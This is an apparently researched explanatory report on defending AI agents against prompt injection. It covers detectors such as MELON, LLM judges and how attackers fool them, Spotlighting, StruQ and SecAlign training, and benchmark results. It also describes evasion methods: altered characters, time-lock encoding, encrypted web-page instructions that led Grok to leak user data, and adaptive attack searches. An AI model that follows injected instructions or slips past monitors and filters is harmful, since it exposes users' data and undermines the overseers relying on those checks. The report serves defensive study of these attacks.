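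MELON, by Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, tests the agent itself. An agent's next action normally depends on what the user asked for. After a successful injection, it depends almost entirely on the text that the tools returned:

P(next action | user's request, earlier actions, tool outputs) ≈ P(next action | tool outputs)

MELON therefore runs the agent a second time at each step. It keeps the same tool outputs but replaces the user's request with a neutral one that normally needs no tools. If both runs produce nearly the same tool call, that call probably came from the tool outputs, and MELON reports an attack.

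For the mail assistant, the ordinary run receives the employee's request for a summary, and the second run receives the neutral request. If both runs try to mail the price list to the same outside address, MELON raises an alert. If only the second run tries, the injection has failed to divert the real assistant, and the employee still gets the summary. The second run may follow the injection sooner because it has no other task, so MELON stores that run's tool calls and compares them with later steps of the ordinary run.

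Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo with three models. Combined with a defence that adds text to the prompt, it reduced the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 0.32%, while the agent completed 68.7% of the users' tasks. MELON needs no training, but every step requires an extra run of the model. It compares only tool calls, so it would miss an injection that merely distorts a summary. It could also raise a false alarm when an employee asks the assistant to do whatever a colleague's email requests, because the right action does come from the email. These results, like those for DataSentinel, come from the designers' own tests, and independent attackers who adapt to a design may do better.

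### When the attacker writes to the judge

A judge is a language model too, and it often reads text that the attacker wrote. The attacker can therefore include a message for the judge along with the instructions for the agent.

HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security products, demonstrated this on OpenAI's Guardrails shortly after the release, using the default model and threshold. Its researchers built a web page containing an injected instruction for an agent to send a secret to an outside address. The judge flagged the page with 95% confidence. When the researchers added text meant to influence the judge's score, its confidence fell just below the threshold, and the agent tried to send the secret. The same approach got a harmful request past a separate OpenAI judge for jailbreaks.

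HiddenLayer concludes that a judge is inherently vulnerable whenever the model it protects is. Its evidence is two successful demonstrations, with no measured success rate and no comparison of different judges. They show that the attack is possible against a widely available product at its default settings, but not that every judge is as easy to mislead as the agent it monitors. Both judges caught the original attack, so an attacker who did not know about the judge would have failed.

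Unit 42's *Auditing the Gatekeepers*, published on 10 March 2026, presents AdvJudge-Zero, a program that searches for short, ordinary-looking text that changes a judge's answer from "no" to "yes". Unit 42 reports that the program bypassed controls 99% of the time across several kinds of model, and says that retraining on the discovered cases can reduce this to near zero. Infosecurity Magazine reported the study as evidence that safety guardrails can be hacked. Unit 42's article also advertises Palo Alto Networks' security products.

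*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025), the research paper behind the program, tested something narrower. It attacked judges that mark answers to questions, mostly in mathematics, and did not try to bypass safety filters. Each judge received a question, the correct answer and a response, and the attack succeeded if the judge accepted a wrong response. Developers use such judges to reward models during training, and the researchers wanted to know whether a model could learn to earn rewards without solving the problems.

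Their highest figures also come from a severe test. The discovered text replaced the whole response, and Li and colleagues counted a question as a success if any text in a large collection (936 in one case) worked. The success rate was above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, while the median for a single text was about 30%. When they instead added the texts to the end of a wrong solution, which is more realistic, the rate was 58% for the most vulnerable judge, 28% for another and at most 23% for the rest.

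The study shows that irrelevant text can change a judge's decision. But Li and colleagues tested neither AlignmentCheck nor OpenAI's judge, and the judges they did test had a different job, so a firm can't use the 99% figure to estimate how often an injected email would get past either one.

### Protecting the judge

One remedy is to use a different model as the judge, since a text that works on the agent may fail on the judge. Li and colleagues' results only partly support this. Texts found with general-purpose models fooled one specialised judge, Omni-Judge, on over 96% of the questions in three datasets. Another, General-Verifier, accepted fewer than 4% of the wrong answers on every dataset, but a different kind of text still fooled it on 32% of the questions in one dataset. HiddenLayer did not test whether its approach works when the agent and the judge come from different developers.

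Developers can also put the untrusted text in its own field of the judge's input and remove any markers that imitate the rest of the prompt. Li and colleagues tested the effect of removing such markers by discarding every attack text that contained special symbols, role labels or answer labels. The attack success rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4% for Omni-Judge, but only from 98.3% to 94.5% for a judge based on the larger model Qwen3-30B, because ordinary phrases also worked. Ye and colleagues found that a text's style can influence a model more than its tag does, which limits the value of labelled fields.

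More evidence supports retraining, although all of it comes from models that judge answers. Li and colleagues retrained judges on the attack texts they had discovered, either sampling the texts without weighting or giving equal weight to each of nine types. They then tested the judges on those texts and on new ones from other model families. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

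| Judge | Attack texts | Before retraining | Sampled as they came | Equal weight per type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | Used in retraining | 99.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Omni-Judge | New | 30.4 | 32.3 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Used in retraining | 99.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | New | 98.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The fall from 99% to near zero in Unit 42's results resembles the results on texts that the judges had already seen. On new texts, Qwen3-30B did just as well, but Omni-Judge did not improve until the researchers balanced the types. When they ran the search again on the retrained judges, they found nothing that worked. But 3,954 further texts collected from two other models still fooled the balanced version of Omni-Judge on 12% of questions. The retrained judges were therefore tested on new attacks, but only ones from the same search method.

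More training examples did not always help. Omni-Judge accepted 4% of the wrong answers after retraining on ten varied texts, but 99.9% after retraining on 50 texts, most of which belonged to two types. Each figure comes from a single training run. Even so, a firm that retrains its judge on every new finding, especially if it does so automatically, should test each version on attacks it was not trained on.

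The remaining option is to keep the attacker's text away from the judge. AlignmentCheck receives the agent's reasoning and actions but not the tool outputs, and Chennabasappa and colleagues recommend scanning even this input with Prompt Guard 2. OpenAI's judge cannot work this way at its second checkpoint, where it must examine what a tool returned. HiddenLayer's web page reached the judge through that checkpoint. Withholding the text should make the judge harder to attack, although an agent that repeats part of an email in its reasoning would still pass the attacker's words on. Chennabasappa and colleagues report no test of how much withholding it helps.

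A judge that cannot read the messages also lacks information it may need. Suppose an employee asks the mail assistant to send an invoice to the address in a supplier's message. The judge cannot check whether the assistant is using the supplier's address or one that an attacker supplied in another email.

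## Can a model be taught to ignore instructions in the material it reads?

The mail assistant has to read the supplier's whole email, including the white text, to summarise it. Its developer can still influence how the model treats what it reads, either by marking outside text before the model receives it or by training the model to take instructions only from the right source.

### Spotlighting

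*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes the three modes of Microsoft's method for marking outside text. The table shows each mode applied to the sentence "The invoice is due on Friday."

| Mode | What the application does | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | Puts a marker before and after the text | `<< The invoice is due on Friday. >>` |
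| Datamarking | Replaces every space with a special character | `The^invoice^is^due^on^Friday.` |
| Encoding | Rewrites the text in base64, a standard way of representing data | `VGhlIGludm9pY2UgaXMgZHVlIG9uIEZyaWRheS4=` |

Delimiting marks only the start and end of an email, so a sentence in the middle of a long one looks the same as any other text. Datamarking repeats the mark between words. Encoding separates the email from the instructions most clearly, but the model has to decode the email before using it.

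Hines and colleagues tested the modes on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to abandon the task and reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if the keyword replaced the whole answer. When GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, summarised the documents without a defence, 50 to 60% of the attacks succeeded. A warning in the system prompt made almost no difference, and delimiters reduced the rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and encoding to 0.0%. When the model answered questions about the documents, the rates were 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

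Datamarking did not reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests, but encoding reduced them considerably because the model made decoding mistakes. GPT-4 handled encoded text well on most tests. Hines and colleagues therefore recommend encoding only for the most capable models and datamarking for the rest. They report in their abstract that the attack success rate fell from over 50% to below 2% with minimal impact on task performance. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not achieve both results at once, because only encoding brought its attack success rate below 2%.

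Hines and colleagues also advise developers to assume that the attacker knows the system prompt. They don't recommend delimiting at all, because an attacker who knows a fixed delimiter can imitate it. For datamarking, they suggest a new random marker for each request. If the marker has k characters from a set of N, the attacker has a 1 in N^k chance of guessing it, or 1 in 3.2 million for five characters from a set of 20. An encoding is unsuitable if an attacker can prepare text that it turns into a readable instruction. They therefore reject ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, although Microsoft later named it alongside base64 as an option.

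It isn't clear why Spotlighting works. Hines and colleagues designed it to show the model where a text came from, but they admit that they lack a clear explanation for its effect. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) offers one for its own version, in which the application inserts a marker into each email every eight characters. The researchers concluded that the markers work mainly by breaking up the tokens of the phrases that trigger an attack. If they are right, the protection depends partly on how a language divides into tokens, and they expected it to be weak for some languages.

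Microsoft later added Spotlighting to Prompt Shields as a public preview. The announcement repeats the 2024 figures, but its sample response lists suspicious passages with a risk level and a reason for each, which the original technique did not do. The developer can block the text or send it to a person for review. The 2024 experiments measured how often an attack diverted a model from its task, so they give little idea of how accurately the preview finds suspicious passages.

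### AgentDojo and prompt sandwiching

Replying with a keyword is much simpler than taking an action through a tool. To test agents, many researchers use AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark behind several of the shield and judge results above. It simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. The original version combined every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, producing 629 test cases from 97 tasks and 27 goals. The benchmark has since grown. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives over 900 combinations, so results from different years may cover different attacks.

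After each run, fixed code checks the simulated accounts to see, for example, whether the agent sent the email or transferred the money. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided a judge model because an injection that misleads the agent might also mislead the judge. They report how often the agent completes tasks without an attack, how often it completes them correctly under attack, and how often it carries out the attacker's goal.

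How often an injection succeeded depended heavily on its wording. Against GPT-4o, an injection presented as an important message from the user succeeded in 57.7% of cases, while a plain request to ignore earlier instructions succeeded in 5.4%. A model that resists one wording may therefore still follow another.

Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool result, so that the genuine instruction is the last thing the model reads. On GPT-4o, it reduced the attack success rate from 57.7% to 27.8%, though Debenedetti and colleagues doubted it would work against an attacker who adapted to it.

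### StruQ: a separate slot for data

Willison had hoped that language models would one day accept instructions and data separately, as databases do. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) approximates this. The application passes the instruction and the data to a small program, which joins them with reserved separators. Before joining them, the program repeatedly deletes copies of these separators from the data until none remain, so an attacker can't insert a real one.

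The separators would achieve little without training, because an ordinary model follows instructions on either side of them. Chen and colleagues therefore trained models on a standard collection of instructions and answers, and left half of the examples unchanged. In a quarter, they added an unrelated instruction to the end of the data. In the remaining quarter, they added a fake reply followed by a new instruction, as if the model had already finished its first task. (Examples without data stayed unchanged.) The correct answer was always the one to the genuine instruction.

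For instance, the instruction might ask for a recipe for the dish named in the data, and the data might contain the word "omelette" and a question about the origins of yoga. The model should give the omelette recipe and not answer the question.

The researchers applied StruQ to two seven-billion-parameter models, Llama and Mistral, and tested whether an injection could make them print a particular word. The most effective handwritten attack succeeded 96% of the time on models without StruQ training. After the training, no handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time, although attacks that an algorithm optimised for each case still often worked. The training had little effect on answer quality for ordinary questions, with Llama's score rising from 67.2% to 67.6% and Mistral's falling from 80.0% to 78.7%. These tests did not involve agents.

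### Meta-SecAlign: rewarding one answer over another

StruQ trains a model only on the right answer. *SecAlign* (2024) uses a wrong one as well. Each training item consists of an input with an injection, the answer to the genuine instruction and the answer to the injected one. In the example above, these are the omelette recipe and the history of yoga. Training rewards the model for making the recipe more likely relative to the history, using a method called direct preference optimisation. It minimises this loss:

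loss = −log σ(β × log(p(good) / p₀(good)) − β × log(p(bad) / p₀(bad)))

Here p is the probability that the model now gives an answer, p₀ is that probability before training, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how strongly a departure from the original model counts. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β set to 1, doubling the probability of the recipe and halving that of the history would reduce the loss to 0.22.

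Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found that this method could severely damage an agent. The table shows their AgentDojo results as percentages.

| Model | Training | Tasks completed when not attacked | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | None added | 59.8 | 14.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta-SecAlign | 84.5 | 1.9 |
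| Qwen3.6-27B | None added | 89.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Meta-SecAlign | 87.6 | 2.2 |

SecAlign's attack success rate of zero means little, because the agent could hardly do anything. The researchers traced much of the problem to the training injections, which always came at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the user's request comes after the system prompt, so the model ignored the request too and returned an empty answer.

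Meta-SecAlign puts 45% of the injections at the beginning of the data and 45% at the end. The other 10% imitate a finished conversation and have to stay at the end. This makes position a less useful clue, so the model has to rely more on whether the text is in the slot for untrusted data. The second change is that the original model writes the answers used in training, one to the clean input and one to the injected instruction alone, so that training doesn't also push it towards another model's style. With GPT-5's answers, 7.7% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded, compared with 1.9% with the model's own answers.

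The increase in completed tasks from 59.8% to 84.5% is unusual, since the other three models the researchers tested on AgentDojo completed slightly fewer tasks after training. The model that improved also failed less often to produce a usable tool call and repeated fewer calls, but the researchers don't know why.

In one test, this kind of training improved a model's handling of harmless commands, like those in a recipe or a manual, although it might have been expected to cause trouble with them. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues asked the Llama model to rephrase commands without carrying them out. The trained version did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original. This is evidence that the model learned to treat instructions as material to work on, at least in short sentences.

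A model that ignores every instruction in an email would fail when the employee wants it to do what a colleague's email asks. This case is difficult for MELON too. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, tests for it by including helpful instructions from third parties. Meta-SecAlign also relies on the application to separate trusted text from untrusted text. If an employee pastes the supplier's message into the request, the injection ends up in the trusted slot.

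The AgentDojo figures come from static attacks, and the researchers say that their model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive ones.

### How current commercial models perform

Commercial developers also train their models to rank system, user and tool text, a method that OpenAI calls the instruction hierarchy. They often report how well this training works in a system card, a safety report published with a new model.

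In July 2026, Anthropic published results for its Claude Opus 5 model on the security firm Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces the comparison table, which gives the probability that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
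| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0 |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Fifteen attempts can mean fifteen fixed texts or one attacker who revises the text after each failure, so the number of attempts alone doesn't make this an adaptive test. The comparison also predates Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September covers, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI (2026) calls the most capable model it has broadly deployed.

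Even a low success rate matters for a system that faces many attacks. If 0.2% of the mail assistant's 10 daily injections succeeded, the firm could expect about seven successful attacks a year. The actual number could be lower or higher, because real attackers may be less skilled or more persistent than those behind the benchmark.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 web-browsing scenarios. The result is strong, but the sample is small. If the true success rate were 2% and the scenarios were independent, a test of this size would show no successful attacks about 7% of the time.

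VentureBeat reports figures from the February 2026 system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, that show the effect of added safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed even without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface and reasoned at length before acting, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. The model's measured vulnerability therefore depended heavily on the task and the number of attempts.

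The success rate for one attempt doesn't reliably predict the rate for many. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rate within 100 would be over 99%. Some scenarios were probably much harder to attack than others, so repeating attacks on those rarely helped.

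### Why the published figures can't be ranked

Attacks on GPT-5 succeed 0.2%, about 20% or 52.6% of the time, depending on the test. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues measured 0.2% on AgentDojo, where the attacker has to make an agent carry out a harmful or unwanted action. They measured 52.6% on the stray-question test by Zverev and colleagues, with added attack techniques. An attack in that test succeeds if the model answers a question hidden in the data. VentureBeat reports the figure of about 20% from an assessment by the technology company Fujitsu.

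Google's Gemini 3 Pro shows a similar spread. On AgentDojo, 2.3% of static attacks against it succeeded. In the Gray Swan results for Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder reports attack success rates as high as 92% for rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Opus 4.5 did better than Gemini when both faced the same benchmark, but a buyer who compared Gemini's AgentDojo result with Opus 4.5's 33.6% within ten attempts would conclude that Gemini was far safer.

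Developers also measure different things, so their scores can't be converted into one another. VentureBeat cites a score of 0.86 for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models on conflicts between system and developer messages, neither of which comes from outside material. For an earlier Claude model, it cites Anthropic's report of preventing 96% of attacks on tool use, or 99.4% with additional safeguards.

Giving several models the same test, as Anthropic did for Opus 5, removes some of these differences. But Anthropic had already measured Opus 4.8 on that benchmark, and familiarity with its attacks could explain part of the improvement. A developer's own product may also include safeguards that the model lacks when a competitor tests it. The results are better evidence about resistance to Gray Swan's attacks than about which company's mail assistant would be safest.

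### What the model sees that a filter does not

Unlike a typical prompt shield, the assistant's model receives the whole email, the employee's request and the list of available tools. An injection works only if the model can interpret it, so the model has everything it needs to detect the attack. Training can improve how the model uses this information without adding another check at run time.

The decision is still probabilistic, and the attacker is trying to mislead the same model that makes it. The model may also ignore an injection without reporting it, so the firm doesn't learn of the attack. A shield would at least give the firm a score and a threshold to adjust.

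A firm that runs its own model has some control over this trade-off. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues show that blending the original and trained versions of a model slightly improves performance but lets more attacks succeed, and requires no further training. A firm that rents a commercial model depends on the developer's training, which can change between versions, so it would have to repeat its tests on each new one.

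## Why can a shield miss text that the model still understands?

Suppose the sender of the supplier's email replaces some letters in the hidden request with similar-looking characters from another alphabet. The mail assistant's model may still recognise the words, because its training data included plenty of misspelt and oddly formatted text. The shield may find only fragments that its own training data lacked, and give the email a low score.

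Most known ways of getting past a shield depend on a mismatch between what the shield can detect and what the model can understand. A shield is usually much smaller than the model it protects and has different training data. It also has less context, and often receives only a single segment of the message without the user's request. Because it runs before the model, it can't check anything that becomes readable only later. Attackers exploit these differences by altering characters or wording, encoding the text, or putting it in an image.

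To succeed, an attack has to pass the shield and still work on the model:

P(success) = P(shield misses the text) × P(model follows the text once it is through)

Altering a text tends to raise the first probability, but it may lower the second.

### Altered characters and altered wording

In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six detectors on 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks. The detectors were Microsoft's Prompt Shields (Azure Prompt Shield in the paper), both versions of Protect AI's detector, the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard, and one detector each from Vijil and Nvidia.

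The researchers altered characters in 12 ways, such as adding accents, inserting invisible characters or replacing letters with lookalikes, none of which requires knowledge of the detector. They also used eight existing programs to alter the wording. Each program estimates which words most influence the detector, replaces or misspells them, checks the new result and repeats.

The table shows the percentage of attacks that each detector labelled harmless. The figures for altered text are averages over all techniques of that type.

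| Detector | Injections, unaltered | Injections, altered characters | Injections, altered wording | Jailbreaks, unaltered | Jailbreaks, altered characters | Jailbreaks, altered wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield | 41.08 | 71.98 | 62.91 | 10.26 | 60.15 | 12.98 |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 61.69 | 77.32 | 95.18 | 1.29 | 51.39 | 24.36 |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 15.85 | 20.26 | 67.87 | – | – | – |
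| Meta, first Prompt Guard | 0.15 | 70.44 | 2.76 | 0.00 | 73.08 | 12.66 |
| Vijil | 0.92 | 87.95 | 14.76 | 0.00 | 91.67 | 35.58 |
| Nvidia NeMo Guard | – | – | – | 12.83 | 72.54 | 65.22 |

Microsoft's detector missed 71.98% of the injections with altered characters, but it had caught only 58.92% of them before the changes. The alterations therefore raised the share it missed by about 31 percentage points. The effect on jailbreaks was larger, at about 50 points.

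A detector that resisted one type of change did not always resist the other. Meta's detector missed few injections with altered wording but most of those with altered characters. The reverse was true of the second version of Protect AI's detector. A firm that tests a shield only with synonyms could therefore miss the shield's main weakness.

The averages also understate what an attacker could achieve by choosing the best technique. Hiding the text in invisible characters attached to an emoji evaded every detector on every prompt. Only this technique and a related one often evaded the second version of Protect AI's detector. Two techniques that always succeeded would alone bring the average across all twelve to 16.7%, most of the 20.26% in the table.

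Microsoft's service returns only a label, so the influential words are harder to find. Hackett and colleagues therefore ranked the words with Protect AI's open detector, which returns a score, and used the ranking against Microsoft's. Seven of the eight programs then did better on injections, and the highest evasion rate rose from 69.96% to 73.11%. The improvement is small, but it means keeping scores secret doesn't fully protect a shield when a similar detector is public.

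### What the evasion rates leave out

Hackett and colleagues placed each detector in front of GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, but counted an attack as successful whenever the detector labelled it harmless. Their success rates therefore don't measure how often the model followed the altered text. The researchers did check whether altered prompts still worked, but they say more rigorous measurements are needed. In one of their examples, replacing a word changes what information the prompt asks for, which slightly changes the attack's goal.

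This matters most for detectors that already missed many unaltered attacks. Suppose a model follows 20% of the original injections that reach it, but only 10% of those with altered characters. With Microsoft's detector, about 8.2% of the original injections would succeed (0.41 × 0.20), compared with 7.2% of the altered ones (0.72 × 0.10). Altering the characters would help the attacker only if the model followed altered injections at least 57% as often as the originals. With Vijil's detector, that threshold would be about 1%.

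These comparisons are approximate. The published results for unaltered injections correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 650, not 476, so they probably include prompts that the researchers later removed as jailbreaks.

The experiment also included no harmless text, so a detector that flagged nearly everything would have looked very robust. Meta found that its first Prompt Guard raised too many false alarms, so some of that detector's resistance to altered wording may have come from a general tendency to flag text.

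Four of the five researchers work at Mindgard, which sells automated security testing for AI systems and benefits when guardrails look weak. Mindgard's *Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield Guardrail Evasion* (2024) had already reported that an attacker could fully evade the service or greatly reduce its accuracy. However, five of the six detectors and both sets of prompts are public, so others can check most of the results.

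### Normalising text before classification

Text normalisation is the most direct defence against altered characters. It converts variants of a character to a standard form before the shield classifies the text, so the full-width "Ｉｎｖｏｉｃｅ" becomes "Invoice". The application can also delete invisible characters at this stage.

Normalisation works only for the variants that its rules cover. The Unicode standard has a normal form that converts full-width letters to ordinary ones but leaves Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones unchanged. Stricter rules can damage legitimate text. For instance, replacing every Cyrillic lookalike with a Latin letter would garble an email in Russian.

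The application should also give the model the normalised text that the shield checked, so that the model doesn't receive an unchecked version.

Meta changed how Prompt Guard 2 splits text into tokens, to make it resist inserted spaces and broken-up words. Chester (2025), in *Tokenization Confusion*, examined the new version soon after its release. The detector standardises the characters, removes all spaces and then splits the result into tokens. Most of the common open models that Chester checked use a method that preserves word boundaries.

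The detector and the model can therefore still divide the same sentence into different words. Chester found attack texts that Prompt Guard 2 labelled harmless and that Qwen, an open model, still understood. He reports no success rate and says he has no formula for texts that models will always accept. He expects firms to use the detector mainly with smaller models they host themselves. Those models may be worse than the largest ones at understanding badly altered text.

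Chennabasappa and colleagues don't give a separate evasion rate for the new tokenisation, so its benefit is hard to judge. The 70.44% in the table applies to the old Prompt Guard and shouldn't count against the new one. Meta still lists attacks adapted to the detector as a limitation.

Microsoft may also have improved its service since Hackett and colleagues finished notifying the vendors in April 2025, but it doesn't seem to have published a retest with the same alterations. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Azure Prompt Shields* cites the study and tells developers to treat the service as a useful signal, not a complete mitigation.

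Normalisation does not help against synonyms, because they already use ordinary characters. More varied training data may help, and Hackett and colleagues suggest that differences in training explain much of the variation between detectors. Synonyms affect a judge model less, because it assesses the agent's action as well as the email's wording.

### Text that takes too long to decode

A shield might be able to decode an encoded message, but it usually doesn't have enough time. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) exploit this limit in *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*. They encode a known jailbreak so that the model has to work through it piece by piece before it can respond. A filter that has to answer in a fraction of a second can't do that for every prompt.

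Another variant makes the text too long for the filter to process at once. Splitting the text into segments, as Meta recommends for long inputs, lets the shield scan all of it, but each segment then contains only a small part of the instruction.

The attack builds on a proof by Ball and colleagues about time-lock puzzles. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create, but solving it takes a fixed number of sequential steps, so adding processors doesn't help. An attacker hides an instruction in a puzzle and puts the puzzle in an innocent-looking prompt. A model with enough time recovers the instruction, but a much faster filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

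Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the proof rules out a filter that is much faster than the model and reliable for every possible model. But Ball and colleagues designed their model to solve such puzzles, so the proof doesn't show that any given product is vulnerable. The encodings that Fairoze and colleagues used have no guaranteed minimum decoding time, and a filter could learn to break a particular one.

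The researchers tested the attack with 12 harmful requests on each of four chat services. All 12 succeeded on DeepSeek, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and 11 succeeded on Mistral's Le Chat. An earlier type of attack using the same cipher never succeeded on DeepSeek, Grok or Le Chat.

Fairoze and colleagues attribute the success to the filters' limited resources. Quanta Magazine (2025) also says the filters let the instructions through because they weren't powerful enough to decode them. But the researchers couldn't inspect the filters inside these services. The cipher should have hidden the text from a filter in the earlier attack too, so the difference in results probably also depends on how the models handled the decoded text.

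Their test of 14 open guard models on 4,000 attack prompts, made from 100 harmful requests and 40 jailbreak variations, provides more direct evidence about filters. As the filter, DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, detected all of the controlled-release attacks but took 70 times as long as the fast classifiers.

If the mail assistant's shield took 70 times as long as the larger version of Prompt Guard 2, it would need about 6.5 seconds per message. Checking a day's 100,000 messages one after another would take about 180 hours instead of 2.6. The firm could limit the slow check to messages that contain encoded text, but it would first have to recognise them. Fairoze and colleagues also argue against blocking all encoded text, because attackers can invent new encodings, and because programmers and students have legitimate reasons to use existing ones.

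These attacks were jailbreaks, in which the user asks the model to decode the text. An attacker who sends an email would first have to get the assistant to decode something the employee never mentioned. That request is itself an injection, although it may look harmless to both the shield and the model.

### Encrypted instructions on a web page

An attack on Grok shows that a model will sometimes decrypt hidden instructions and follow them. *Zero-click Grok data theft* (August 2026), by Adversa AI, a company that sells AI security products, describes a web page that contains encrypted instructions, the key and a request to decrypt them. When a user asks Grok to summarise the page, Grok decrypts the instructions in its code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. It then follows them and sends the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and conversation to the attacker's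 server.

Neither a shield nor a language model can decrypt strongly encrypted text just by processing it, even with the key, because a program has to do the calculation. A filter that scans the page on arrival therefore finds unreadable characters and a request to run some code, and more time would not have helped it in this case.

The decrypted instructions reach the model as the output of its own tool. Adversa AI argues that Grok trusted them more than it would have trusted the same words on a web page, but reports no experiment comparing the two.

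*Исследователи обошли защиту Grok и Gemini, отправляя ИИ зашифрованные промпты* (2026), from the Russian security magazine Xakep, reports a success rate of about 40% in 20 attempts since June 2026. Most of the failures came from decryption mistakes rather than from Grok detecting the attack. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 60%.

Adversa AI used a related method to make Gemini reveal its system prompt and produce content it normally refuses. Here the user supplied the encrypted text, so this was a jailbreak. Gemini also encrypted the forbidden content before returning it, which left a filter on the final output with nothing readable to check.

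xAI acknowledged the report in June but gave no date for a fix, and Adversa AI could still reproduce the attack on 19 August. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) notes that the researchers didn't report the Gemini attack to Google, because Google's disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks. The attack became much less successful against Gemini over the summer anyway. Adversa AI doesn't know whether Google changed its filters, the model or both, so the decline tells other developers little about which defence works.

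### Scanning again after decoding

If a text becomes readable only after the first scan, the application can scan it again. In the Grok attack, a shield that checked every tool result would have received the decrypted instructions as ordinary text. It could still have missed them, but the encryption would no longer have helped the attacker. OpenAI's Guardrails toolkit already has a checkpoint for tool results.

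Adversa AI reports that its own product stopped a reproduction of the attack against a coding agent as soon as the decoded text appeared. This supports the idea, but it is a single demonstration by the seller, with no false positive rate. Extra scans can produce more false positives, since some of the detectors that Liu tested often flagged harmless tool outputs.

When the model decodes the text itself, as in controlled-release prompting, there is no tool result to scan. The readable text first appears in the model's output, so the application has to check that output, including any reasoning the user can see. Fairoze and colleagues found that some services removed harmful content from the final answer but still displayed it in the model's reasoning.

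In the Gemini attack, the model encrypted its answer inside the sandbox, so the application would also have to inspect the text that the model passes to the sandbox, before the encryption runs.

A developer could also treat any encrypted block that comes with decryption instructions as suspicious. Adversa AI recommends using this only as a reason for review, never for automatic blocking. Most of its other advice is to restrict what an agent can do, which works whether or not a filter recognises the attack.

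### Text in images

A text-only shield can't check images, but many current models can read the words in them. The sender of the supplier's email could move the hidden request into a company logo, and the shield would score only the harmless text around it.

Meta's LlamaFirewall had this limitation at its release in April 2025. Chennabasappa and colleagues planned to extend it to images and audio.

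In the meantime, an application can extract the words from each image and send them to the shield. This closes the gap only if the extraction program finds everything the model can read. If the program misses faint lettering that the model recognises, the shield never receives the request.

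## Do the defences hold when the attacker adapts to them?

Most of the success rates so far come from static attacks, written without a particular defence in mind. An adaptive attacker tries a text, sees how the system responds and revises the text. The sender of the supplier's email, for instance, could keep rewriting the hidden request until the price list arrived.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks against 12 published defences. Ten address prompt injection, and two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, address jailbreaks. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, and published the study at the USENIX Security conference.

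### Four ways to search for an attack

The researchers used four methods that all repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores the results and uses the best texts to write the next batch.

Gradient methods use a model's internal calculations to estimate which token changes would help the attack. They need access to the model's weights and are still unreliable, so the researchers used them only against RPO. In reinforcement learning, an attacking model gets five tries per session and sees the defended system's response after each one. Training rewards its better attempts. The researchers ran 32 sessions for each case.

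The search method needs no training. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrites earlier attempts eight at a time, and a second model scores each result from 1 to 10. A program keeps a varied pool of the best attempts. The search stops after 800 attempts.

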